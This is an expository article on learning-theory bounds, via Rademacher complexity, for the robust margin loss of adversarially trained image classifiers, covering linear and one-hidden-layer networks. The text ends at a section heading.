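# Rademacher complexity bounds for the robust margin loss in adversarial learning

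## The robust margin loss and the complexity that controls it

Rademacher complexity bounds for the robust margin loss are theorems in statistical learning theory, the study of how well a model fitted to a finite sample will do on new data. They concern classifiers whose inputs an adversary may alter. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. The usual defence is adversarial training, which at each step searches for a small change to each training input that raises the model's loss, then fits the model to the altered inputs. A model trained this way often resists attacks on its training data but fails under attack on new data, and the theorems put an upper limit on the difference.

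A large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images motivated this line of work. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) quotes figures for a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories. The network classified about 96% of perturbed training images correctly, but only 47% of perturbed test images. It was trained with the method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which finds perturbations by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, moves the input back inside the permitted range. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same 47% for a network that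 classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so only its resistance to perturbation failed to carry over to new images. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, the same paper reports robust accuracy of around 90% and little gap between training and test images.

More recently, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained VGG-19, a convolutional network, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 0.02% of the perturbed training images and 58.92% of the perturbed test images, a wider gap than the one from 2018.

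Other training methods narrow the gap considerably. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight methods on one wide residual network and found gaps between 2.86 and 10.36 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Adding each gap to the matching test accuracy gives a robust training accuracy of only about 64% to 68%, so these networks are far from fitting their perturbed training data. Robust test accuracy has risen as well. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list 55.27% for plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, a strong ensemble of attacks, and reach 72.03% with a different architecture, 50 million synthetic images and an extra training signal from a diffusion model.

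Robust accuracy on test data also depends on the length of training. In robust overfitting, it peaks and then declines while robust error on the training data keeps falling. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that this effect becomes more severe on CIFAR-10 as the permitted perturbation grows.

Schmidt and colleagues gave a reason to expect such difficulty with any training method. In their model, the data come from two spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one for each class. With suitable parameters, a single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. But any learning algorithm needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to learn a classifier that resists a perturbation of constant size in every coordinate. That result concerns one family of distributions, and they left bounds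 that hold for every distribution as an open problem. Yin and colleagues approached this problem using Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension, an older measure of the size of a class of classifiers, looked less promising. As Yin and colleagues note, Cullina and colleagues had proved that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so this measure cannot explain the extra examples that robustness requires.

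### Margins, the ramp and the worst input

Suppose a classifier f gives a score to each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input x with correct label y is

M(f(x), y) = (score of class y) − (highest score of any other class).

A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large one means the correct class scores well above every other class. The adversary may replace x with any input in the perturbation set B(x), usually all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The common choice on CIFAR-10 is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

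Counting errors directly is awkward for theory, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can cause the jump. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope of width γ > 0:

φ(t) = 1 if t ≤ 0; φ(t) = 1 − t/γ if 0 < t < γ; φ(t) = 0 if t ≥ γ.

The robust margin loss of f at (x, y) is then the largest value of φ(M(f(x′), y)) over all x′ in B(x).

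This maximum equals φ of the smallest margin over B(x). Let x̂ be a point of B(x) at which the margin is smallest, which exists because B(x) is closed and bounded and the scores of a network are continuous. Every other x′ in B(x) has a margin at least as large, and φ never increases as its argument grows, so the ramp loss at x′ is at most the ramp loss at x̂. The adversary can therefore solve the same problem for every γ by finding an input in B(x) with the smallest margin.

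The robust margin loss also lies between two error counts. If the smallest margin is zero or below, the adversary can force an error (counting ties as errors), and the loss is 1. If the smallest margin exceeds γ, the loss is 0. Hence

robust 0-1 error ≤ robust margin loss ≤ robust error at margin γ,

where the last term is 1 whenever some x′ in B(x) has a margin of at most γ. On test data the lower count is the one of practical interest. On training data the upper count is convenient, since one can estimate it by attacking the network and looking at its margins.

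For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, three classes have scores 2x₁, x₁ and 2x₂, and the correct class is the first. At x = (0.5, 0.2) the scores are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, so class 2 has the highest score among the incorrect classes and the margin is 0.5. Let the adversary move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. The lead over class 2 is x₁, which can fall to 0.4. The lead over class 3 is 2x₁ − 2x₂, which can fall from 0.6 to 0.2 at x′ = (0.4, 0.3), where the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest margin is therefore 0.2, and it is set by class 3 instead of class 2. With γ = 0.4, the ordinary ramp loss is 0 because 0.5 exceeds 0.4, but the robust margin loss is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. This lies between the robust 0-1 error, which is 0, and the robust error at margin γ, which is 1. If ε doubles to 0.2, the adversary can reach (0.3, 0.4), where class 3 scores 0.2 higher than class 1, and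 all three robust losses equal 1.

One can find the worst input for this toy classifier by hand, but generally not for a deep network, so experimenters use an attack instead. An attack can miss the worst input, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the true robust error. Madry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. The theorems below concern the exact maximum.

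### Random signs and the generalisation theorem

The robust risk of f is its expected robust margin loss on a new example from the data distribution, and the empirical robust risk is its average robust margin loss over the n training examples. The robust generalisation gap is the robust risk minus the empirical robust risk. A small gap does not by itself mean that f is robust. When Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19 without perturbations, it misclassified every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so the gap was zero.

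For a single f chosen before seeing the data, the two averages would be close by the law of large numbers. But training chooses f by looking at the sample, and may well pick one whose empirical risk is low partly by luck. The remedy is to bound the gap for all members of a class at once, and the price depends on how rich the class is. Rademacher complexity measures that richness. Let H be a class of functions, let z₁, …, zₙ be the sample, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

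Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ sup over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ],

where E averages over the signs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes it as a measure of how well the class can fit data with random labels.

A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. Suppose instead that the losses in H can take every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample. Then for any signs, some h equals 1 exactly where σᵢ = +1, so the largest sum is the number of plus signs. This number averages n/2, so the complexity is 1/2, the maximum for any class of losses between 0 and 1. A class with two members, the constant losses 0 and 1, has complexity of about 0.4/√n, and one hopes to prove the same 1/√n decline for richer classes.

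Adversarial Rademacher complexity, or ARC, is the same quantity for the class of robust losses:

ARC = (1/n) · E[ sup over f of Σᵢ σᵢ · max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of φ(M(f(x′), yᵢ)) ].

The maximum over x′ is inside the sum and does not depend on the signs σᵢ. Where σᵢ = +1, the supremum over f and the maximum over x′ both raise the sum. Where σᵢ = −1, the maximum lowers the sum while the supremum raises it, so one cannot merge them into a single supremum.

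The basic theorem, which Yin and colleagues obtained as a direct corollary of the ordinary one, is as follows. For losses between 0 and 1 and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every f in the class satisfies

robust risk ≤ empirical robust risk + 2·ARC + 3·√(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

Combined with the two error counts, the bound implies that the probability that an adversary can force a mistake on a new example is at most the fraction of training examples with a smallest margin of γ or less, plus the same two terms. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses a bound of the same kind for two classes.

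Let G be the largest gap over the class. Every loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n, and G therefore stays close to its average over samples. To bound that average, one draws a second, imaginary sample to represent the data distribution. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample reverses the sign of one difference and leaves the distribution unchanged, which introduces the random signs and the factor 2. A further concentration step replaces the average complexity with the complexity on the actual sample. This argument holds for any bounded loss, adversarial or not, as long as the examples are independent, so all the difficulty lies in bounding ARC. Yin and colleagues did so for linear classifiers in 2018, as did Khim and Loh independently, but in deep networks the worst input changes with the weights and the standard proofs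 no longer work.

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.022, which accounts for very little of a gap like VGG-19's. Xiao and colleagues set γ for that network at the 5th percentile of its margins on perturbed training images, so about 5% of those images have margins at or below γ. The inequality is then roughly 0.589 ≤ 0.05 + 2·ARC + 0.022, so ARC is at least about 0.26. This calculation is loose because the theorem requires a γ fixed in advance and PGD may have missed some worst inputs. Still, 0.26 is more than half of the largest possible value, and any correct bound on ARC for a class that contains this network must be at least that large.

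Yin and colleagues point to a known lower bound: the largest generalisation gap in the class is at least the Rademacher complexity, up to constants and terms that shrink with n. A large ARC therefore means that some member of the class generalises badly, so the theorem is not wasteful in that sense. Training may not select that member, however, so the method can be criticised as pessimistic.

### Removing the ramp, counting functions, measuring weights

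Proofs that bound ARC use a few main tools. One is Ledoux and Talagrand's contraction inequality, which removes the ramp loss from the complexity term. If φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that φ(s) and φ(t) differ by at most L·|s − t|, then applying φ to every function in a class multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most L. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so L = 1/γ.

For example, take one training point and two networks whose smallest margins there are 0 and 0.2. The supremum is 0.2 when the sign is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so the complexity of the margins is 0.1. With γ = 0.4, the robust losses are 1 and 0.5. The supremum is then 1 when the sign is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1, so the complexity of the losses is 0.25. This equals 1/γ = 2.5 times 0.1, so the inequality is tight here. If the margins were 0.5 and 0.7, both losses would be 0, and so would their complexity. Awasthi and colleagues explain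 that the step applies to robust losses because the robust loss is a function of the smallest margin. However, the step does not remove the minimum over B(x).

A cover approximates an infinite class of functions with a finite set. A ζ-cover of H is a set of functions such that every h in H lies within distance ζ of one of them, where distance is the root mean square difference on the sample. The covering number N(ζ) is the size of the smallest such set. Xiao and colleagues illustrate it with the functions x ↦ wx for weights |w| ≤ M and inputs |x| ≤ B. Two weights that differ by at most ζ/B give functions within ζ of each other, so a grid of about MB/ζ weights covers the class. With M = 2, B = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the four weights −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 suffice. For a model with k weights, the size of the full grid is the product of the grid sizes for each weight, and the logarithm of the covering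 number grows in proportion to k.

Dudley's integral turns covering numbers into a bound on complexity. For a class that contains the zero function and whose members have root mean square at most 1 on the sample, one common form is

Rad(H) ≤ (12/√n) · ∫₀¹ √(log N(ζ)) dζ.

Dudley's integral comes from approximating each function by a coarse cover, correcting it with a finer one, and continuing. Each correction is small, and choosing the best among N candidates contributes a factor of only about √(log N). For the linear functions above with M = B = 1, N(ζ) is at most 1/ζ rounded up, so the integral is slightly over 1 and the bound is about 13/√n. If every input is +1 or −1, the true complexity is about 0.8/√n. Dudley's integral therefore gives the right rate in n, but with a constant about sixteen times too large. The larger constant doesn't change how a bound scales, but it greatly affects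 whether the bound falls below 1.

Bounds for networks also need a measure of the size of each weight matrix, and papers use several norms for this. The table gives four of them for the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and for a 512 × 512 matrix whose entries are all ±1/√512 and whose columns are mutually perpendicular.

| Norm | Definition | 2 × 2 matrix | 512 × 512 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
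| Spectral | Largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector's Euclidean length | 1.41 | 1 |
| Frobenius | Square root of the sum of squared entries | 2 | 22.6 |
| (2,1) | Sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns | 2.83 | 512 |
| Entrywise ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute values of the entries | 4 | about 11,600 |

The larger matrix does not lengthen any vector, but its entrywise ℓ1 norm is in the thousands. Two similar-looking bounds can therefore differ enormously on a wide network if one uses spectral norms and the other uses (2,1) norms, and a bound whose formula does not mention width may still depend on it through the norm. Conventions for applying the (2,1) norm also vary. Yin and colleagues define it by columns, as here, but apply it to the transposed weight matrix, so they sum the lengths of the rows.

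The ℓ1 norm of the weights determines how much an ℓ∞ attack can lower a linear score. In the three-class example, the lead over class 3 was 2x₁ − 2x₂, with weights (2, −2). An adversary who could move each coordinate by ε lowered this lead by 4ε, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of those weights.

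## Linear classifiers and one hidden layer: when the worst input can be written down

For a linear classifier, the smallest margin over B(x) has a simple formula, and a bound on ARC follows from it in a few lines. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ. The margin is then y⟨w, x⟩. Under an ℓ∞ attack the adversary may move every coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others. Moving xⱼ lowers the margin by at most ε|wⱼ|, and the adversary achieves this by moving xⱼ against the sign of y·wⱼ. Adding up the coordinates gives

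min over x′ in B(x) of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

The attack thus lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, which is the main reason the linear case is easy.

### The two-sided bound

The contraction inequality bounds ARC by 1/γ times the Rademacher complexity of the smallest margins, so it is enough to study the latter. Suppose the class contains all w with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and write u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σᵢ σᵢ. The complexity of the smallest margins is

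R̃ = (1/n) · E[ sup over w of ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ ].

Let R be the same quantity with ε = 0, which is the ordinary complexity of the linear class. Yin and colleagues proved that, for q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1 and some constant c between 0 and 1,

max{ R, cεW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ R̃ ≤ R + εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

For the upper bound, the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the two terms can be bounded separately. The term ⟨w, u⟩ contributes R, because σᵢyᵢ is a random sign just as σᵢ is. The term −εv‖w‖₁ is largest at w = 0 when v is positive, and at the w with the largest ℓ1 norm when v is negative. By Hölder's inequality, this norm is at most W·d^(1/q), and a vector with equal entries attains it. Since v is as often negative as positive and E|v| ≤ √n, the term contributes at most εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n). This is half of the extra term in the theorem, and Awasthi and colleagues state the bound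 with the factor ½.

Their proof of the lower bound uses two symmetries. Reversing all the signs turns u and v into −u and −v without changing the average. Replacing w by −w reverses ⟨w, u⟩ but leaves ‖w‖₁ unchanged. Hence R̃ also equals the average of sup[−⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁]/n and the average of sup[⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁]/n. Taking the mean of the last expression and the original cancels the norm term and gives R̃ ≥ R. Taking the mean of the two new expressions cancels the inner product instead and gives R̃ ≥ εW·d^(1/q)·E|v|/(2n). By Khintchine's inequality, E|v| is at least √(n/2), so the lower bound holds with c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35.

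Yin and colleagues based their proof on a closed form for the supremum, W·‖u − εv·sgn(u)‖_q, which is exact only if εv ≤ |uⱼ| for every j. Otherwise, the best weight on some coordinate is zero and the closed form is too large, so it remains valid as an upper bound but not as a lower bound. The theorem still holds because the symmetry argument does not need the closed form.

A sample with one example shows why the attack cannot reduce the complexity. Let x = (1, 0), y = +1, ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Without an attack, the supremum is 1 for either Rademacher sign. With the attack, it falls to 0.9 when the sign is +1, since every w loses some margin. When the sign is −1, it rises to √(1.1² + 0.1²), about 1.105, because a lower margin now increases the sum. The average is about 1.002, slightly more than 1. The excess comes from the second coordinate, which is 0 in x but which the adversary can still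 change.

For a dataset the size of MNIST (d = 784, n = 60,000), with ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the theorem's extra term is 0.1 × 28/245, or about 0.0114, under an ℓ2 constraint and 0.1/245, or about 0.0004, under an ℓ1 constraint. For comparison, R is at most about 0.041 under the ℓ2 constraint if the images have Euclidean length 10. All three figures still have to be divided by γ.

The advantage of the ℓ1 constraint is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because W = 1 gives a much smaller class under the ℓ1 norm than under the Euclidean norm. A weight vector with all 784 entries equal to 1/28 has Euclidean length 1 and ℓ1 norm 28. An ℓ1 class that contains it needs W = 28, and then the extra term is 0.0114 again. The constraint therefore helps when a good classifier can put most of its weight on a few coordinates.

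### Other attacks and the role of dimension

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, arrived at almost the same formula. They replace a classifier by its worst value over the perturbation set, a step they call the supremum transform, and then apply ordinary learning theory to the new function. They limit two norms of the weights separately. Under an ℓ∞ attack, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁ and inputs of Euclidean length at most B, their bound on the complexity is

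M₂B/√n + εM₁/(2√n).

The dimension does not appear here, and Khim and Loh concluded that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation. Yin and colleagues took their theorem as evidence that robust generalisation can be hard. The two results are consistent, and the conclusions differ because of what is held fixed as d grows. If M₁ is fixed, the attack adds a term of order 1/√n. If only M₂ is fixed, M₁ can be as large as √d·M₂, and the factor √d returns. Showing that this factor is unavoidable requires a lower bound, which Khim and Loh did not prove.

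Khim and Loh also give a refinement for the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − margin). The robust hinge loss on the training data is at most the ordinary hinge loss plus ε‖w‖₁ times the fraction of training examples whose robust hinge loss is positive. A related approach, distributionally robust classification, guards against every distribution near the training data and adds the full ε‖w‖₁. When a good robust classifier exists, the fraction is small and Khim and Loh's bound is tighter.

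Awasthi and colleagues extended the two-sided theorem to attacks in any ℓr norm with r ≥ 1. The attack now lowers every margin by ε‖w‖_r\*, where r\* is the dual exponent, defined by 1/r + 1/r\* = 1. The same proof gives an upper bound of R + εWD/(2√n) and a lower bound equal to the larger of R and εWD/(2√2·√n), with

D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

| Attack | Norm limit on w | D | D for d = 784 |
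|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | √d | 28 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | d | 784 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | √d | 28 |
| ℓ1 | any | 1 | 1 |

The factor disappears exactly when p ≤ r\*, and they recommend choosing the regulariser accordingly. However, the rows of the table are not comparable at equal ε. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 on 784 pixels can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 2.8 gives the same extra term under an ℓ2 constraint. In this case the dimension factor only measures how much larger the ℓ∞ ball is than the ℓ2 ball with the same ε.

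Their analysis also improved the bound on R itself for 1 < p < 2. Suppose four examples lie on different coordinate axes, each at distance 1 from the origin, with p = 4/3 and W = 1. Then n·R is 1.41, while the older bound gives 3.46 and the new one gives 1.86. The two bounds are equal at p = 2.

### Several classes

With K classes, let class k have weights w_k with ‖w_k‖ₚ ≤ W. Under an ℓ∞ attack the smallest margin is the minimum, over the incorrect classes k, of

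⟨w_y − w_k, x⟩ − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁.

The reduction now depends on the correct class and on its rival, so it is no longer the same for every example. Yin and colleagues handle this by taking the rivals one at a time, since the complexity of a maximum of K functions is at most the sum of the K complexities. Then they sort the examples by label, and within each label the reduction is constant again. The result is

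ARC ≤ (2WK/γ) · [ ε√K·d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) · Σ_y E‖Σ_{i: yᵢ=y} σᵢxᵢ‖_q ].

The generalisation theorem doubles this. The margin bound printed in the paper omits the doubling, though the proof requires it. With ten classes and the figures used above, the doubled ε term is about 1.45/γ under an ℓ2 constraint and 0.05/γ under an ℓ1 constraint. For images of Euclidean length 10 and an ℓ2 constraint, the remaining term can be as large as 5.2/γ, whereas the ordinary multi-class bound quoted in the paper gives 1.6/γ for the same images. Much of the looseness therefore comes from sorting the examples by label and would remain even if ε were 0.

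Both terms can grow like K^(3/2), while the ordinary bound grows like K. Yin and colleagues proved a matching lower bound only for two classes, so it is unclear whether the attack really worsens the dependence on K.

### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions of the theory on linear classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. They trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen images so that the gap would be large. The objective was the robust cross-entropy loss plus λ times the entrywise ℓ1 norm of the weights. Because the worst input has a formula, they computed each perturbation exactly instead of using PGD. They ran every combination of ε and λ ten times, each with a fresh sample of images, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the gap. The gap shrank as λ grew.

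To study the effect of dimension, they set λ = 0 and made two more versions of the dataset. One has 196 pixels per image and replaces each 2 × 2 patch with a single pixel equal to the square root of the sum of the four squared values. The other has 3,136 pixels and replaces each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. All three versions of an image have the same Euclidean length, so the ordinary term of the bound should stay about the same. With ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the extra term in the two-class theorem is 0.044 for 196 pixels, 0.089 for the original 784 and 0.177 for 3,136. The gap in the experiment also increased with the number of pixels.

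This agrees with the theory, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension. A classifier that gives weight w to an original pixel and one that gives w/2 to each of its four copies have the same scores and the same Euclidean norm, but the second has twice the ℓ1 norm. An attack of size ε on the enlarged images therefore does as much damage as one of size 2ε on the originals. Giving the copies equal weights never raises the robust training loss, so enlarging the images largely amounts to doubling ε. The experiment supports a dependence on the product ε√d, and under an ℓ2 constraint ε and d enter the extra term only through this product.

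They also trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the whole MNIST training set, using PGD and the same ℓ1 penalty. The gap again shrank as λ grew. The linear theorems do not cover this network, and PGD gives only a lower bound on its robust error. In all these experiments, a worse fit to the training data could also shrink the gap, so the plots alone do not show that the penalty improves robust accuracy on new images.

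### One rectified linear unit

The simplest way to extend a linear classifier towards a network is to apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Awasthi and colleagues consider the functions y·max(⟨w, x⟩, 0). The ReLU never decreases, so the adversary still does best by pushing ⟨w, x⟩ as far as possible in the harmful direction, and the worst input for the linear function is also a worst input here. The smallest value that the adversary can reach is y·max(⟨w, x⟩ − yε‖w‖_r\*, 0).

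Their upper bound is the linear one, R + εWD/(2√n), except that R leaves out examples with label +1 and ‖x‖_r ≤ ε. On such an example, the adversary can bring the unit to zero whatever w is, so all members of the class agree and the example adds nothing to the complexity. Real images usually have norms much larger than the permitted perturbation, so few would be left out.

The lower bound depends on the data. For each direction of w, it sums the squared outputs of the unit on the attacked examples, so examples where the unit is off add zero. The bound contains the same factor D/√n as in the linear case if, in the direction where ‖w‖_r\* is largest, the unit's output is proportional to ε‖w‖_r\* on a constant fraction of the examples. If the unit is off for nearly all of them, the bound is close to zero. Awasthi and colleagues left open how close the upper and lower bounds are in general.

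### The worst input for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·ρ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), where ρ is the activation function. The worst perturbation for any single unit is obvious, but the adversary must choose one perturbation for all the units, and the worst one may differ from unit to unit.

For ReLU units and an ℓr attack, Awasthi and colleagues proved that some worst input lies at the full distance ε from x if ‖x‖_r ≥ ε or if m < d. A shorter argument than theirs shows why. These networks have no constant offsets, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. At a point strictly inside B(x), y·f can therefore be lowered by shrinking the point slightly towards the origin if y·f is positive, or by stretching it slightly if y·f is negative. So some minimum lies on the boundary of B(x) or at the origin, and the origin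 is strictly inside B(x) only when ‖x‖_r < ε. If m < d, some direction is perpendicular to every wⱼ, and the adversary can move along it to the boundary without changing the output.

The network f(x) = |x|, made of one unit with weight 1 and another with weight −1, shows the exception. Let the correct label be +1 and ε = 0.1. At x = 0.3 the worst input is 0.2, on the boundary of the interval of allowed inputs, but at x = 0.05 it is 0, in the interior.

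For ℓ2 attacks they also described the perturbation itself in terms of three sets of units: those whose input ⟨wⱼ, x′⟩ is positive at the worst input x′, those where it is zero, and those where it is negative. When y = +1, part of the perturbation brings the inputs of the units in the zero set to zero. The rest moves against Σ aⱼwⱼ, summed over the positive units, in directions that keep those inputs at zero.

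Take f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) at x = (0.5, 0.05), where f is 0.55, and let ε = 0.1. If the adversary treats both units as active, it moves diagonally to (0.429, −0.021), where f is 0.429. If it ignores the second unit, it moves to (0.4, 0.05), where f is 0.45. The worst input is (0.413, 0), where f is 0.413. To reach it, the adversary lowers x₂ by 0.05, which switches the second unit off, and can then lower x₁ by √(0.1² − 0.05²), about 0.087.

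The three sets depend on the worst input, which is still unknown, so the description gives a condition that a worst input satisfies but no way to find one. With m units, each in one of three states, there may be up to 3^m cases to check.

### Two bounds for one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues' first bound for these networks does not use this description. It holds for any Lipschitz activation function that equals 0 at 0, which includes the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent but not the sigmoid. The weights satisfy Σⱼ|aⱼ| ≤ Λ and ‖wⱼ‖ₚ ≤ W.

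The proof covers the weights with a finite grid and replaces each network f by the nearest network g on the grid. The smallest margins of f and g are close, even though the two networks generally have different worst inputs. To see this, suppose y = +1 and let x° be the worst input for g. The smallest value of f is at most f(x°), which is close to g(x°), the smallest value of g. Exchanging f and g gives the inequality in the other direction. Neither inequality requires a formula for the worst input.

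Massart's lemma finishes the proof. It states that N functions with values between −C and C have complexity at most C·√(2·log N/n). For an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and p ≤ r\*, the complexity of the smallest margins is then at most

WΛ·(maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖_r + ε)/√n · (1 + √(d(m+1)·log(36n))).

(The paper prints the logarithm in more than one form; this one follows from its proof.) Larger values of p multiply the bound by D, but the square root remains for every p. It is roughly the square root of the number of weights in the network, m(d+1), because d(m+1) is close to that number.

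For d = 784, m = 100 and n = 60,000, the bracket is about 1,076, and dividing it by √n gives 4.4. The product of the other factors is the largest output that any network in the class can produce. If γ exceeds that output, every training example counts as an error at margin γ. Otherwise, the bound on ARC is at least 4.4. The generalisation theorem therefore gives no information at this size for any values of W, Λ and γ. Twice the bound on ARC could fall below 1 only with about six million examples or more.

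The second bound does use the structure of the worst input, and it contains neither m nor √d. It requires ReLU units, an ℓr attack with 1 < r < ∞, and ‖xᵢ‖_r ≥ ε for every training example. The condition on r is needed because the description of the worst input relies on a differentiable norm, and it excludes the ℓ∞ attack.

Each network sorts the training examples into groups. Two examples are in the same group if every hidden unit has the same sign (positive, zero or negative) at both of their worst inputs. Within a group, the attacked network behaves like a linear function, so the linear argument applies. Let Π be the largest number of groups any network in the class produces, and C the number of different groupings the class can produce. Apart from norms of the data and weights, the bound is C·√Π/√n.

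The usefulness of the bound depends on the size of these two quantities. There cannot be more groups than examples, so Π ≤ n, but the bound is only useful if Π is far smaller. Awasthi and colleagues show that it can be, in a special case with ℓ2 attacks, perpendicular weight vectors wⱼ and equal output weights. There Π is at most m to a power of order 1/ε², so the bound depends on the width again, and the power is very large for small ε. They also need the zero set to be empty, and take this to follow from the perpendicular weights. However, in the example with (0.5, 0.05), the weight vectors are perpendicular and the second unit is exactly zero at the worst input, so the condition is a further assumption.

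The factor C is a bigger problem, because the paper does not bound it and it enters the result without a logarithm. For a single unit in the plane, with small ε and n examples in different directions from the origin, the examples change sides one at a time as w turns through a full circle. This produces on the order of n groupings, so C/√n grows like √n and the bound gets worse with more data even for this simple class. Awasthi and colleagues present the result as a framework for future work, and it has not removed the dependence on width in practice.

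### Networks close to their starting weights

The problem also becomes simpler if the network stays near its random initial weights V₀, where its output is nearly linear in the weights. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) bounds the complexity of this linear approximation over all weights V with ‖V − V₀‖ ≤ B. It considers two-class problems with inputs of Euclidean length at most 1 and a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, and only the hidden weights are trained.

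Linearity in the weights does not make the classifier linear in the input, so the worst perturbation still has no known formula. The proof splits the attacked output into the ordinary output and the change that the perturbation causes. A known theorem covers the ordinary part. For the change, the proof uses the fact that a given perturbation has a similar effect on all networks in the class, since they share the same features and have similar weights. It then covers the space of weights. If τ is the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation, the complexity of the smallest margins is, with high probability, at most

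B/√n + (Bτ̃/√n)·(1 + √(m·log(mn/τ̃²))),

where τ̃ is a quantity that is 0 when τ = 0 and otherwise grows roughly like √τ in wide networks. Simply assuming the worst possible change for every example would give a perturbation term that grows in proportion to m and does not shrink with n.

Unlike the grid bound above, this bound has no factor √d. It still has a factor √m, but only in the perturbation term. This factor matters even for weak attacks. With m = 1,000, n = 60,000, a failure parameter of 0.01 and perturbations of length 0.01, τ̃ is about 0.42 and the perturbation term is about 60 times the ordinary one.

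For the gap to vanish, the width m must grow more slowly than the number of examples n, but the linear approximation improves only as m grows. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* satisfies both conditions by letting m grow like √n. With suitable step sizes, early stopping and an exact attack during training, the robust logistic loss then converges to the lowest value any classifier can reach. Whether width harms robust generalisation is less clear. The paper cites results in linear regression where extra parameters do harm it, but also Madry and colleagues' observation that wider networks resist attacks better, especially when the perturbations are small.

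### Why more layers defeat the formula

Xiao and colleagues group the linear and one-hidden-layer results together as attempts to work with the optimal attack, and note that a closed form for this attack becomes intractable in deeper networks. But a deep ReLU network without offsets still scales with its input, so the argument that puts the worst input on the boundary of B(x), or at the origin, works at any depth. The network is also linear on any region where no unit switches on or off, and there the harmful direction is still opposite to its gradient.

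A second hidden layer makes the regions and gradients depend on the weights in a more complicated way. With one hidden layer, unit j switches at the fixed plane where ⟨wⱼ, x′⟩ = 0, so one can list the cases by which side of each of the m planes the input lies on. A unit in a second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first-layer outputs, so its effective weights on the input depend on which first-layer units are on. Its switching surface therefore bends wherever it meets a first-layer plane, and the cases can no longer be listed using m fixed planes.

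The reduction in the margin also changes. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, it is ε‖w‖₁ for every example. For a deep network, as long as the attack stays within one region, it is ε times the ℓ1 norm of a product of all the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Different examples have different inactive units, and changing one matrix alters the effect of all the others, so the supremum over weights no longer splits into an ordinary term and a single random sum v. For networks, both Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh instead used larger losses that they could analyse. The linear lower bound still applies to deep networks, because a class limited only by the product of its spectral norms contains linear classifiers.

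## Why the standard proofs break for deep networks

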